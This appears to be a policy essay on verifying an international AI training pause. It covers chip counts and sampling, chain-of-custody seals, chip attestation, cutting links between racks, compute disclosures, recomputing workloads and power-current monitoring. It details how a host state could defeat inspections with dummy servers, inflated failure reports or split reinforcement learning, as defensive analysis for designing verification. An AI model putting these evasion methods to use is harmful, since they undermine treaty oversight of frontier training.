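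Dummies have allegedly already been used on a large scale, in the Supermicro smuggling case. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working copies of servers where a South-East Asian company was supposedly storing its purchases, after the real servers had gone to China. Some allegedly stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto boxes and dummies.

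One of the two, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dummies fooled anyone. A visitor who only matched stickers to a list would not have noticed them, but switching on a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed them.

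### From the building plan to the chip

The host first stops moving equipment, so that inspectors don't count the same chips in one hall in the morning and again in another in the afternoon. The host could also move chips between sites during the months of first visits, so inspectors should tag or seal what they have counted before they leave.

Next, the inspectors compare the building with its plans. Fourteen racks need only about 40 square metres, including aisles, so comparing total floor areas would not reveal a hidden room in a building of 20,000 square metres. Inspectors have to measure room by room. Following the electricity may be easier, because 14 racks draw about 1.7 megawatts. Inspectors can trace each large cable from the main switchboard to the equipment it supplies, and then do the same with the cooling pipes.

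They also walk through every room, including basements, plant rooms and offices, and check any containers parked outside. In the halls, they number and count the racks. At five minutes a rack, five pairs would take about 23 hours to cover all 1,400.

The two sides then choose which racks to open. Neither should control the choice, since the host could steer inspectors away from dummies and the inspectors could pick a customer they wanted to spy on. In one simple method, each side secretly writes down a number from 1 to 1,400. They reveal the numbers and add them, subtracting 1,400 if the total is above 1,400, then open the rack with the resulting number. For a large sample, the two sides could use longer numbers to start an agreed random-number program. The draw has to include every rack, because if the host could exclude 70, it could put all its dummies there.

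At each chosen rack, a technician pulls out the trays while the inspectors count the chips and read their serial numbers. The inspectors compare the serial numbers with the register, and later with records from outside the site. Scher and colleagues point out that both chipmakers and server companies such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro hold inventory data. A serial number that the maker never issued, or that turns up at two sites, needs an explanation.

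The inspectors then have to show that the object with the serial number is a working chip of the declared type. A timed calculation is a good test. The host disconnects a server from the network, so that it can't pass the problem to chips elsewhere, and runs a program that both governments have examined in advance. The inspector supplies a random starting number at the last moment. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations in a minute, which would take an ordinary server processor doing five trillion a second about 80 minutes. The program should also fill the declared memory, since speed alone can't distinguish an H200 from an H100.

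Finally, inspectors compare the total with the site's power and cooling. The 1,400 racks would draw about 168 megawatts at full load, before cooling. This comparison can catch only large errors, because an extra 14 racks would add just 1%, which is easily lost in normal changes in demand, and operators often build in more power capacity than they initially need. Inspectors could detect much smaller discrepancies if the host switched off the declared racks, because the 1.7 megawatts drawn by 14 extra racks would then stand out.

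Many chips on the register will not be in racks. The register should give each chip a status: installed, spare, in transit, away for repair, or broken and awaiting destruction. Inspectors count the spares in the stores and look inside crates in the loading bay. They can confirm the chips away for repair only at the repair depot, so the depot has to be a declared site too. Boxed servers need stricter tests than installed ones because a boxed dummy could pass by looking real, without the power use and work that inspectors would expect of a server in a running hall.

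### How many racks to open

Suppose a site has *N* racks, of which *d* are false, and inspectors open *n* at random. The chance that a particular false rack escapes is 1 − *n*/*N*. Treating the racks as independent, the chance that all *d* escape is (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Call the greatest acceptable chance of missing them all β. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − β<sup>1/*d*</sup>)

Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (2022) that the IAEA uses this formula to plan its inspections of nuclear material. In these inspections, *d* is the number of items an operator would have to divert to obtain a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. The agency accepts a higher β where it considers the state more credible or the plant less sensitive.

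For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05. If 70 of the 1,400 racks are false, 0.05<sup>1/70</sup> is 0.958, and the inspectors must open 1,400 × (1 − 0.958), or about 59 racks. If only 14 are false, they must open 270.

| False racks | Chips missing | Racks to open for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 10,080 | 23 | 30 | 46 |
| 70 | 5,040 | 46 | 59 | 90 |
| 14 | 1,008 | 213 | 270 | 393 |
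| 7 | 504 | 393 | 488 | 675 |
| 1 | 72 | 1,260 | 1,330 | 1,386 |

The formula is slightly cautious. The exact chance of finding no false rack is

(*N* − *d*)! × (*N* − *n*)! ÷ (*N*! × (*N* − *d* − *n*)!)

where *N*! means *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1. Using this, inspectors would need 58 racks instead of 59, or 269 instead of 270. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compared the two methods for the IAEA and found that the approximation adds at most three samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

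Finding a small fraud requires opening more racks than finding a large one, so the negotiators have to decide how many missing chips would matter before anyone can say how many racks to open. If opening and testing a rack takes half an hour, five two-person teams would need about six hours for 59 racks and 27 hours for 270. The larger sample and the 23-hour walk past every rack would together just about fit into four long days.

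The arrangement of the dummies also matters. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where an operator takes most or all of the material from a few items, from partial and bias defects, where it takes less from each of many items. For chips, a gross defect would be a whole rack of dummies, a partial defect would be a rack with a few dummies, and a bias defect might be a rack full of chips slightly worse than the declared model.

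Suppose the host replaces 1,008 chips, about 1% of the site's total, with dummies, and inspectors open 59 racks and test four chips in each. The chance of testing at least one dummy is 91% if the host has spread them evenly over the site, but only 45% if it has put them all in 14 racks. A cheating host therefore does better to concentrate the dummies, and inspectors gain more from opening more racks than from testing more chips in each. With 270 racks opened and two chips tested in each, the chance of detection is about 95% if the dummies fill 14 racks and over 99% if they are spread evenly. This takes 540 tests, compared with 19,440 to test every chip in the 270 racks.

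Spreading false racks across several sites doesn't help the host avoid detection. If inspectors open the same share of racks at every site, their chance of finding at least one of 70 false racks is the same whether those racks are in one building or 70. Opening 4.2% of all racks in the country gives them a 95% chance of finding one.

If inspectors find no dummies in a sample of 59 racks, they have good grounds to think that fewer than 70 racks are false, but there could easily be a dozen. They will also find honest errors. If 0.5% of the serial numbers in the register are wrong, reading every number in 59 racks will reveal about 21 mismatches. Inspectors need to record real chips with wrong numbers separately from dummies.

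A 45% chance of detection on each visit may still deter some governments. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Such a government might not accept that risk, especially with several visits a year, though it might if it expected a decisive gain from one secret training run.

### Sites with mixed or older hardware

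The formula assumes every rack has the same computing power, which is often untrue. A site might have 1,000 older racks of 32 H100s each and 400 newer racks of 72 Blackwells each. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, a newer rack has 180 H100-equivalents and an older one has 32. The average per rack is about 74.

Suppose the inspectors want to detect the loss of 2,520 H100-equivalents. Based on the average rack, they would expect this loss to involve 34 false racks, and would open 119 racks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the host could remove the same amount from 14 of the newer racks, which would reduce that chance to 71%. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines the nuclear version of this problem, in which the operator takes the material from as few items as possible.

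Inspectors can fix this by dividing the racks into groups of similar items, which the IAEA calls strata, and sampling each group separately. At this site, they would open 78 of the 400 newer racks and 38 of the 1,000 older ones. The total of 116 is three fewer than before, and it restores the 95% chance. Items within a group are still never identical, which Lee and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the IAEA's method. Inspectors should put any unusually powerful racks in a separate group and open a larger share of them.

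Older hardware also causes practical problems. Labels wear off, purchase records go missing, and technicians rebuild servers with parts from several others. Retired machines often sit in storage for months. Some older chips also have no secure electronic identity, so inspectors have to rely on physical examination and timed tests.

### Can a chip prove its own identity?

Inspectors can identify some newer chips electronically. The manufacturer builds a secret number, called a private key, into the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random message, and the chip uses the key to produce a signature that the inspector can check with a matching public key. Nvidia's H100 already has such keys, which cloud customers use to confirm that a chip is genuine (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

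Where this works, a computer could query all 100,800 chips in far less time than inspectors would need to open 59 racks. It would detect individual missing chips, and the host could keep its equipment covered. A physical count is slow and normally covers only a sample, but it lets inspectors see the chips directly.

But the owner controls everything around the chip. If a well-equipped government extracted the private key, a cheap device could give the right answers in place of the missing chip. Even without the key, the owner could forward the inspector's message to the real chip in another building and send back the reply. Beijing would also worry that Nvidia had kept copies of the keys for Washington, and Washington would have the same worry about Huawei.

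In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think existing chips are probably not secure against a capable state with physical access. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, current chip security was not designed to stop such an attacker from extracting a key and faking a chip's location.

Measuring how long a chip takes to reply can show roughly where the reply comes from, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the device that sent it is at most 150 kilometres away, or about 100 if the signal went through optical fibre. Several dozen servers around the world could take these measurements for less than a million dollars over several years, according to research that Ansari cites. This would help detect that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to a nearby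 building, and a stolen key would defeat the method altogether.

Better hardware is not ready yet. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure processors in tamper-proof boxes would take one or two years to develop, then about another year to make and fit next to existing chips. Both countries would then need to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way to bypass the hardware. Another idea is to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy exactly. Ansari says this still needs research into whether it is secure and feasible.

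For a short pause, the electronic check works best with an inspector beside the server and the network cable unplugged. The host then can't forward the question to another machine, and a device with a stolen key would fail the timed calculation. The inspector can read serial numbers more quickly this way and has reason to believe the answers.

### Keeping track between visits

Even a perfect count could be out of date the next morning, and Ansari notes that inspections can't provide continuous monitoring. Chain of custody provides evidence between inspections that counted chips have stayed where they were. It usually aims to make interference detectable afterwards, because preventing it is harder. Ansari thinks detectability is the right standard for AI hardware and compares it with the IAEA's approach to nuclear material.

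Seals are the simplest tool. Each has a unique number and a pattern that is hard to reproduce, such as random scratches or glitter. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they fit the seal and compare it with the photograph when they return. A seal on a rack door would be broken whenever technicians opened the rack to make repairs. Failure rates vary, but if 5% of chips failed each year, there would be 5,040 failures a year, or 3.6 per rack. After three months, repairs would have broken the seals on about 60% of the racks.

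Sealing the trays is more useful. The site has 25,200 trays, so 1,260 failures in three months would affect at most 5% of them. Inspectors could then check the seals on the unopened trays and concentrate on those that technicians had opened. To hide 1,008 dummies in the opened trays, the host would have to fill 252 of the 1,260. Opening 15 of these trays at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a dummy. A return visit could be much shorter than the first, provided the seals are hard to remove and replace unnoticed.

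Inspectors can put a tamper-evident tag on each spare they have tested, so they don't have to test it again. The hair dryer in the Supermicro case shows why an ordinary sticker isn't enough. A tamper-evident tag tears or changes appearance when someone heats or lifts it.

Cameras can watch the aisles, storerooms and loading doors. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to want to install their own, and say these should focus on whether anyone removes, adds or alters chips. The host will want them pointed away from screens and cabling. One compromise is a camera that takes a still picture every few minutes and stores it on site, in a box that needs a key from each side to open. Each rack shown open in the pictures should have a matching entry in the repair log. Cameras are also good at recording preparations for an inspection. In the Supermicro case, surveillance cameras filmed the two men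 working on the dummies, according to the Department of Justice.

At the exits, vehicles matter more than people. An employee taking out one chip a day would need almost three years to remove 1,008, though 50 employees doing the same would need only three weeks. Inspectors should X-ray every crate and open some of them, because they can't tell much from the outside of a box. The servers in Malaysia, for example, were mislabelled.

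Power meters provide a further check. A meter on a rack's supply would show at once if the rack had lost all its chips, because it would stop drawing 120 kilowatts. Removing a single tray cuts the load by about 7 kilowatts, which would be hard to distinguish from a change in the rack's workload. The host could also fit a heater to keep the reading steady. Meters are therefore more useful for identifying racks to inspect than for confirming that nothing has changed.

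### Failures, replacements and deliveries

Chips removed as broken can easily add up to a missing stock, because every large site produces a steady flow of them. The table shows the flow from the 100,800-chip site at several assumed failure rates.

| Assumed failures per year | Chips per year | Chips per day | Equivalent in full racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,008 | 3 | 14 |
| 3% | 3,024 | 8 | 42 |
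| 5% | 5,040 | 14 | 70 |
| 9% | 9,072 | 25 | 126 |

At a 5% annual failure rate, one year's failed chips would fill 70 racks, the same number of dummy racks that inspectors open 59 racks to detect. If nobody checked the chips that the host scrapped, it would not need dummies. It could report working chips as broken, install the permitted replacements, and send the working chips elsewhere. Inspectors would still find 100,800 real chips on every visit. If the host received no replacements, the declared stock would fall to about 86,400 in three years, and nobody would know how many of the missing 14,400 still worked.

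The host could gain many working chips by slightly exaggerating its failure rate. If 3% of chips fail each year and it reports 5%, it gains 2,016 working chips a year from this site, or 1,008 during a six-month pause. Across the extrapolated national stocks, the same two-percentage-point difference would come to about 640,000 H100-equivalents a year in the United States and 80,000 in China.

Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count until inspectors certify their destruction, which avoids arguments about the true failure rate. The host would keep broken chips in a locked, filmed cage until the next visit. Three months of failures would be only 1,260 chips, so storage is not a problem.

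A dead chip can't sign a message or complete a timed calculation, so the host might hand over a dummy and keep the real one. Inspectors can compare the chip's surface with any photographs from the first count, and cut some chips open to check for the right silicon. If a fifth of the 1,260 were dummies, cutting open 15 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors can also use repair logs to find dummies that are still in the racks, because dummies don't break down. At 3.6 failures per rack each year, 14 racks should need about 50 repairs a year. If the log showed none for those racks, inspectors would know to open them. The host could invent repairs, but it would then have to produce broken chips to match.

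When chips leave the site for repair or arrive as deliveries, the sender's and receiver's records must match. The sender lists the serial numbers, and the chips stay on its account until the receiver confirms them. The IAEA does something similar for nuclear material. Every quarter it sends governments a list of foreign shipments and receipts that it can't match, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity. If negotiators treated 1,008 chips as a significant quantity, the equivalent cutoff would be about two chips. Quarterly lists would be too slow for a six-month pause, but warehouses already scan parcels as they arrive, so daily matching should be possible.

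Ordinary criminals also steal deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes thieves who hack accounts, fake GPS signals and take shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total. A tracking device on a lorry is therefore weak evidence of where the chips went. It would be better for inspectors to seal each crate at the packaging plant and for data centre staff to open it on camera.

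Records are useful even when they fail to stop a diversion. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the manufacturer of a server found in China said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia. That gives investigators a place to start, but they would know more if every later owner had also been required to register the server.

### What inspectors could do now

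Published reviews agree that counting is among the most practical parts of verification. They are less confident about hardware that has to resist tampering.

| Task | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visit sites and count chips | Almost immediately | MIRI |
| Check the identity and number of chips | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Keep a register of owners and locations | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
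| Monitor everything entering and leaving | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Locate chips by reply times | Two to four years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Make tampering with chips evident | One to five years | Scher and Thiergart |

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in November 2024. They warned that even the simple approach could be very difficult at first, because millions of chips were already in use and they knew of no central system for tracking them. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and a chip register as a near-term prospect. But Ansari also cites a study in which Miles Brundage and colleagues judge that demanding audits are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. These audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

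In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also conclude that, until researchers make substantial progress, a state could probably get round both the security features in chips and the monitoring devices attached to them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. These would help with a count too, since the technicians who service a hall are likely to know which racks never need servicing.

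Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure at a working AI data centre. Nvidia counted chips at Megaspeed's sites on a similar scale, but the count could not show where the missing chips were. The visits in the Supermicro case involved stored servers and much weaker checks than a treaty would need. Nuclear inspectors have used the sampling formula for decades, but the seals, the timed calculation and the examination of dead chips don't have a comparable record in data centres.

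Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat proposed methods. A government could do this in its mock inspections by hiding 14 racks of dummies among 1,400 and sending in inspectors who didn't know where they were. It could then measure the share of dummies that inspectors recognise after opening the rack. If that share were 80%, opening 270 racks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy instead of 95%, and inspectors would need to open 338 to get back to 95%. If one kind of dummy passed every test, opening more racks would not help, and the inspectors would need a better test.

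## Checking that counted chips are not training frontier models

Even a perfect count would not show what the chips are computing. The 100,800 Blackwells at the example site are equivalent to about 252,000 H100s, so they could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under 12 days. If inspectors came every three months, they could find every chip in place on two consecutive visits even though the host had completed seven such runs between them.

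Inspectors can prevent or detect frontier training on counted chips in several ways, from cutting off the electricity to rerunning a sample of the site's computations. Crude methods, such as cutting the power, need little new technology and expose few secrets, but they also stop a lot of legitimate work.

### Switching the site off

The host shuts down the servers and then opens the circuit breakers that feed the halls. Inspectors trace the cables from each breaker and seal the breaker open. They do the same for backup generators and batteries, which could power a hall without the grid. A sealed meter on the incoming supply sends its readings to both governments, so they would detect a restart on grid power within minutes instead of at the next visit.

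An inspector can check the meter's reading with a thermometer, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A rack drawing 120 kilowatts would warm cooling water flowing at two litres a second by about 14°C. In a hall that has been off for a day, the racks are at room temperature and any water still circulating leaves about as warm as it entered.

A shutdown is the easiest state to confirm because the site's power draw should be close to zero. Lighting, alarms and fire protection still need some power, though, and an allowance set too high could leave enough for significant training. One per cent of the site's normal load would run 14 racks, which would need three years for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but less than 12 days for 10<sup>24</sup>. The systems that stay on should therefore have their own small supply and meter.

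Shutting down a data centre stops every service it runs, including safety research. If an H100 costs $31,000 and lasts five years, six idle months waste about $3,100 of its value. Across the extrapolated national stocks, that comes to about $100 billion for the United States and $12 billion for China. These figures are probably too high for newer chips, which cost less per unit of computing, but they leave out lost sales. David (in Somerville) sees finer verification tools as the way to turn data centres back on, and thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if those tools were closer to ready.

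### Cutting the links between racks

Another approach is to leave the chips running but make it hard for racks to work together. In a large training run, each group of racks processes different text and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The groups must combine their results before the next step, or they would end up with different models. A typical run needs at least thousands of these steps, one after another.

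Inference needs much less communication than training. A modern rack can usually hold a complete model, and it only has to receive questions and send back answers. A developer might have to rewrite some software so that a single rack handles each conversation, but most services could continue.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes two levels of restriction on traffic between racks. Technicians could replace the fast links, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ordinary copper connections that carry about 100 megabytes a second. If the racks only need to handle text, devices on the cables could check that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second.

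The lower limit is based on Google's published traffic. In late 2025 Google had roughly three million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. At 100 H100-equivalents to a rack, each rack would receive about 6,000 tokens, or around 20 kilobytes, a second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second leaves room for busy periods but would rule out most video and make it difficult to run AI agents that work from screenshots.

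The effect on training depends on the size of the update that racks have to exchange. For a model of one trillion numbers, stored at 16 bits each, a full update is two terabytes. The essay uses a much smaller update of ten gigabytes, which is plausible with heavy compression. The time to send one copy is:

| Link speed | Two-terabyte update | Ten-gigabyte update |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second (normal) | 5 seconds | 0.025 seconds |
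| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 100 seconds |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 28 hours |
| 1 kilobyte a second | 63 years | 116 days |

At 100 megabytes a second, sending a thousand full updates would take 231 days, but sending a thousand compressed ones would take 28 hours. Unplugging the fast cables would therefore do little to stop a developer who compresses updates well. At 100 kilobytes a second, even the compressed updates would take more than three years. The last row applies if inspectors can also verify 99% of the traffic leaving each rack, so that only 1% could carry anything else.

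### What training would still be possible

A rack disconnected from other racks can still train a model. One rack of 72 Blackwells could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 160 days, although a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take it 44 years. Cutting the links between racks would therefore help enforce a high cap, but during a six-month pause every new rack in the country could exceed the MIRI draft's cap by itself.

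Developers can also make racks exchange updates less often. Each rack trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the developer then merges the copies. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites Google research in which this method cut the number of exchanges about 2,000-fold with little loss of quality. It estimates from another experiment that racks might need to merge only every four days. Compressing a two-terabyte update a hundredfold would leave 20 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send at the strict limit of 100 kilobytes a second, so in theory even that limit leaves enough time between merges.

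This is much less certain to work for a frontier model. Training a trillion-parameter model takes 10 to 20 terabytes of memory, about as much as a whole rack has. The example site has 1,400 racks, and nobody has published a test at anything like that scale. Covenant-72B, one public run of this general kind, used about 20 copies of a 72-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. A developer with 5% of its chips at a secret site could in principle use the declared 95% for attempts and the secret 5% for learning from the best of them. Several papers cited in the essay suggest that discarding most attempts does little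 harm, because the model learns very little from most of them.

The declared racks would need regular copies of the improved model, and the limit would slow their delivery. At 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte piece of a model would take more than eight hours to arrive. But the essay suggests that reinforcement learning can tolerate delays of a few hours, and concludes that current prototypes for limiting communication would probably be ineffective against it. Inspectors would also have to check what the racks were sending and receiving.

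### Reading the records

Large data centres already record which jobs ran, who started them, and which chips they used. Inspectors can begin by adding up the chip-hours in these records. The example site has about 34 million chip-hours in a fortnight, so if its log accounts for only 25 million, the host has to explain the other nine million. If the host says the chips were idle during those hours, the power meters should show a corresponding drop.

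Inspectors can test whether the log is complete by interviewing staff. A big training run needs engineers on call to restart it when chips fail. Inspectors could ask several of these engineers separately which jobs had caused the most trouble that month, then look for those jobs in the log. Like whole-lab inspection, this would work better at a busy company than at a secret project with its own staff.

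In November 2026, Dean and Larsen (2026) of AI Futures Project proposed a standard way to publish such records, called verified compute allocation disclosures, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would record all its computing in four classes: research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, and monitoring. Every entry would give the user, the type of chip and the time. Research jobs would also list their code and data, along with any other jobs they started. Entries for customer inference would show whether the company later trained on the results.

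People and AI classifiers would then decide which jobs helped make AI more capable. In one hypothetical example, such work takes 66% of a company's computing before a slowdown and 20% afterwards, while the share for serving customers rises to 51%. The company might publish its figures every two weeks, after an outside auditor checked them. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as harmless, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

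A sample of thirty projects is enough to find large-scale misclassification. If 10% of the supposedly harmless computing were going to forbidden work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they believe additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. If that means 6% of all the computing, it would be accurate enough to tell whether a company had cut its research from 66% to 20%, but much too loose to verify a ban on frontier training. Over six months, 6% of the computing at the example site alone is about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the American stock is more than 100 times larger.

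The proposal is meant to slow companies down, and its developers don't claim it would do more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

Enforcement between rival governments would also be harder. Dean and Larsen want companies to make their disclosures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties, such as financial reports. Those penalties could deter an American executive from lying to American regulators, but they wouldn't deter a company whose own government had told it to lie. Inspectors from the other country would therefore need access to the underlying logs.

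Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan short of shutting off the GPUs needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute to break any rule. Lifland also warns that if only large training runs stop, researchers could keep finding better methods through smaller experiments, then use them all at once when training resumes. Records of how much compute goes to research would help governments limit this.

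*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues, however, that verifying total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to guard against covert development. Two jobs of the same size can have very different purposes, and inspectors need evidence about the computations themselves to tell them apart.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

Workload verification tries to provide this evidence without letting inspectors browse through the host's systems. For an inference-only rule, it could work as follows:

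1. The host declares which models it will run and gives inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file.
2. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on every cable that enters or leaves the site, and record its hashes.
3. The inspectors later choose some questions and answers at random, and the host produces the original data. The hashes show whether it is the same data that went through the cable.
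4. An isolated computer runs the chosen questions through the declared model. If the answers match, the chips were doing what the host said.

Part of a training update sent out as an "answer" would fail the last step, because the declared model would not produce it from the question. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives an example of a broader rule that would also require developers to register with an independent body hashes of every saved version of a model in training.

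Inspectors can keep the cost down by checking a random sample of answers. If they check one in 1,000, the host has only a 5% chance of sending 3,000 false answers without any being checked. To send a ten-gigabyte update in four-kilobyte pieces, the host would need 2.5 million false answers, and inspectors would expect to check about 2,500 of them. Even if the isolated computer used for checking were ten times less efficient than the host's, the checks would add only about 1% to the cost of computing.

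The calculation assumes that an honest answer always matches, which isn't yet true. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order when they are busy, and the rounding differences occasionally change a word in the answer. A cheating host could therefore blame some mismatches on rounding. Software can remove most of the variation, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports losing about 5% in speed by doing so.

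Secrecy is a harder problem because the inspecting country will not trust a checking computer built by the host, and the host will worry that one built by the inspectors could leak its secrets. If physical isolation limited any leak to one kilobit a second, a model made up of a trillion eight-bit numbers would take about 250 years to leak, but a 20-page description of a new training method would take less than ten minutes. Cryptographic proofs would avoid this problem but are extremely slow. In one informal test on tiny models, a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

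### Prototypes and how far they have got

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a tap that would hash everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. The tap splits the light in the optical fibres with passive parts, so the two countries don't have to agree on a processor they both trust. It would also remove hidden signals, such as those in the timing of messages, that a later check of the data would miss. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

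Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes a testbed that the startup Lucid Computing runs on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the methods, and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the results more credible than a developer's own demonstration.

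Data centres are much larger than these pilots, and their internal networks are faster. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists several unsolved problems with tapping the fast links between chips. Splitting the light might leave the signal too weak without amplification, and a tap would have to reassemble data that is spread across several lanes. It is also unclear whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps in time.

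To judge how good the tools need to be, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds. Its author thinks that meeting any one of them would probably make training impractical with present methods:

| Check | Level needed | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute answers | Less than 0.01% of traffic unexplained | About 1% |
| Wipe each rack's memory and reload only declared models | Every few minutes | About 24 hours for one rack |
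| Show that declared inference fills the chips' time or memory | More than 95% | No robust demonstration |

Wiping memory would stop a host from gradually building up a secret model on the declared racks. To prove that it has wiped a rack, the host fills the memory with random data, and inspectors ask for parts of it back. Based on an early test by Amodo, a wipe takes 24 hours, and the test apparently also left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, but that is still too slow.

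Even tools that met a threshold might work for only a limited time. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that evade them, unless AI systems were doing the research, in which case there might be no delay. A year would be enough for a six-month pause but not for a ten-year agreement. The author first called it an open question whether anyone could install such tools quickly, but in a later note judged it feasible and expected prototypes of some of them within months.

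### Identifying training from the electric current

Power measurements need less co-operation from the owner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current through it, to record 23.4 hours of a GPU idling, training and running inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference. Anything that looked different would set off an alarm, so fitting the model required no examples of cheating.

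The method flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson mixed training with permitted inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of legitimate work.

One false alarm is a good result for a single monitor, but the same rate across all 100,800 chips at the example site would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips triggered them together, as a large training run should. They would have to test whether this worked in a full hall, where chips running the same service might also set off false alarms together.

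The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out idling, the fault is easy to notice because the alarm sounds almost constantly when the chip is idle. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal and later miss it with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors should be present for the recording, and they may need a new one whenever the host changes its models. The method probably also couldn't detect declared racks generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since that work is inference.

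### When the tools could be ready

Estimates of when these tools could be deployed differ widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates one to two years for the technology in AI Futures Project's plan, which aims to keep at least 98.5% of China's chips at sites the United States can audit. The writer had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, so has some reason to be hopeful. Harack and colleagues estimate five years.

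The optimistic figure is plausible for a working system at a few sites, but it seems too short for a system that both governments would trust at hundreds of sites after trying to break it. On either estimate, a six-month pause that began now would end before the equipment was ready, so inspectors would have to rely on shutdowns and cut cables, supported by logs and interviews.

### Should inference come first?

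According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, the "Verification Plan" in AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would develop checks for inference first and for training later. Inference is easier to check because each answer depends on a fixed model and a small amount of text, so a checking computer can reproduce it with few resources. A step of training depends on everything the model has learned so far, and repeating it can require terabytes of data. Cankaya also wants the first demonstration of network taps to cover inference only.

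Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference alone, but doesn't dispute that these tools are useful or argue for going straight to verified training. Training verification would check that training stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui calls this arguably more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

The two positions conflict mainly over how to divide money and people. For a first pause, the case for prioritising inference checks is strong, because a government that can check only inference can still let hospitals and businesses keep the AI services they already use. But governments would then have tools for only one kind of agreement. They couldn't enforce a FLOP cap, or approve a training run for medicine or safety research, without trusting the developer or watching the run themselves. Pressure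 for such exceptions would grow the longer the pause lasted.

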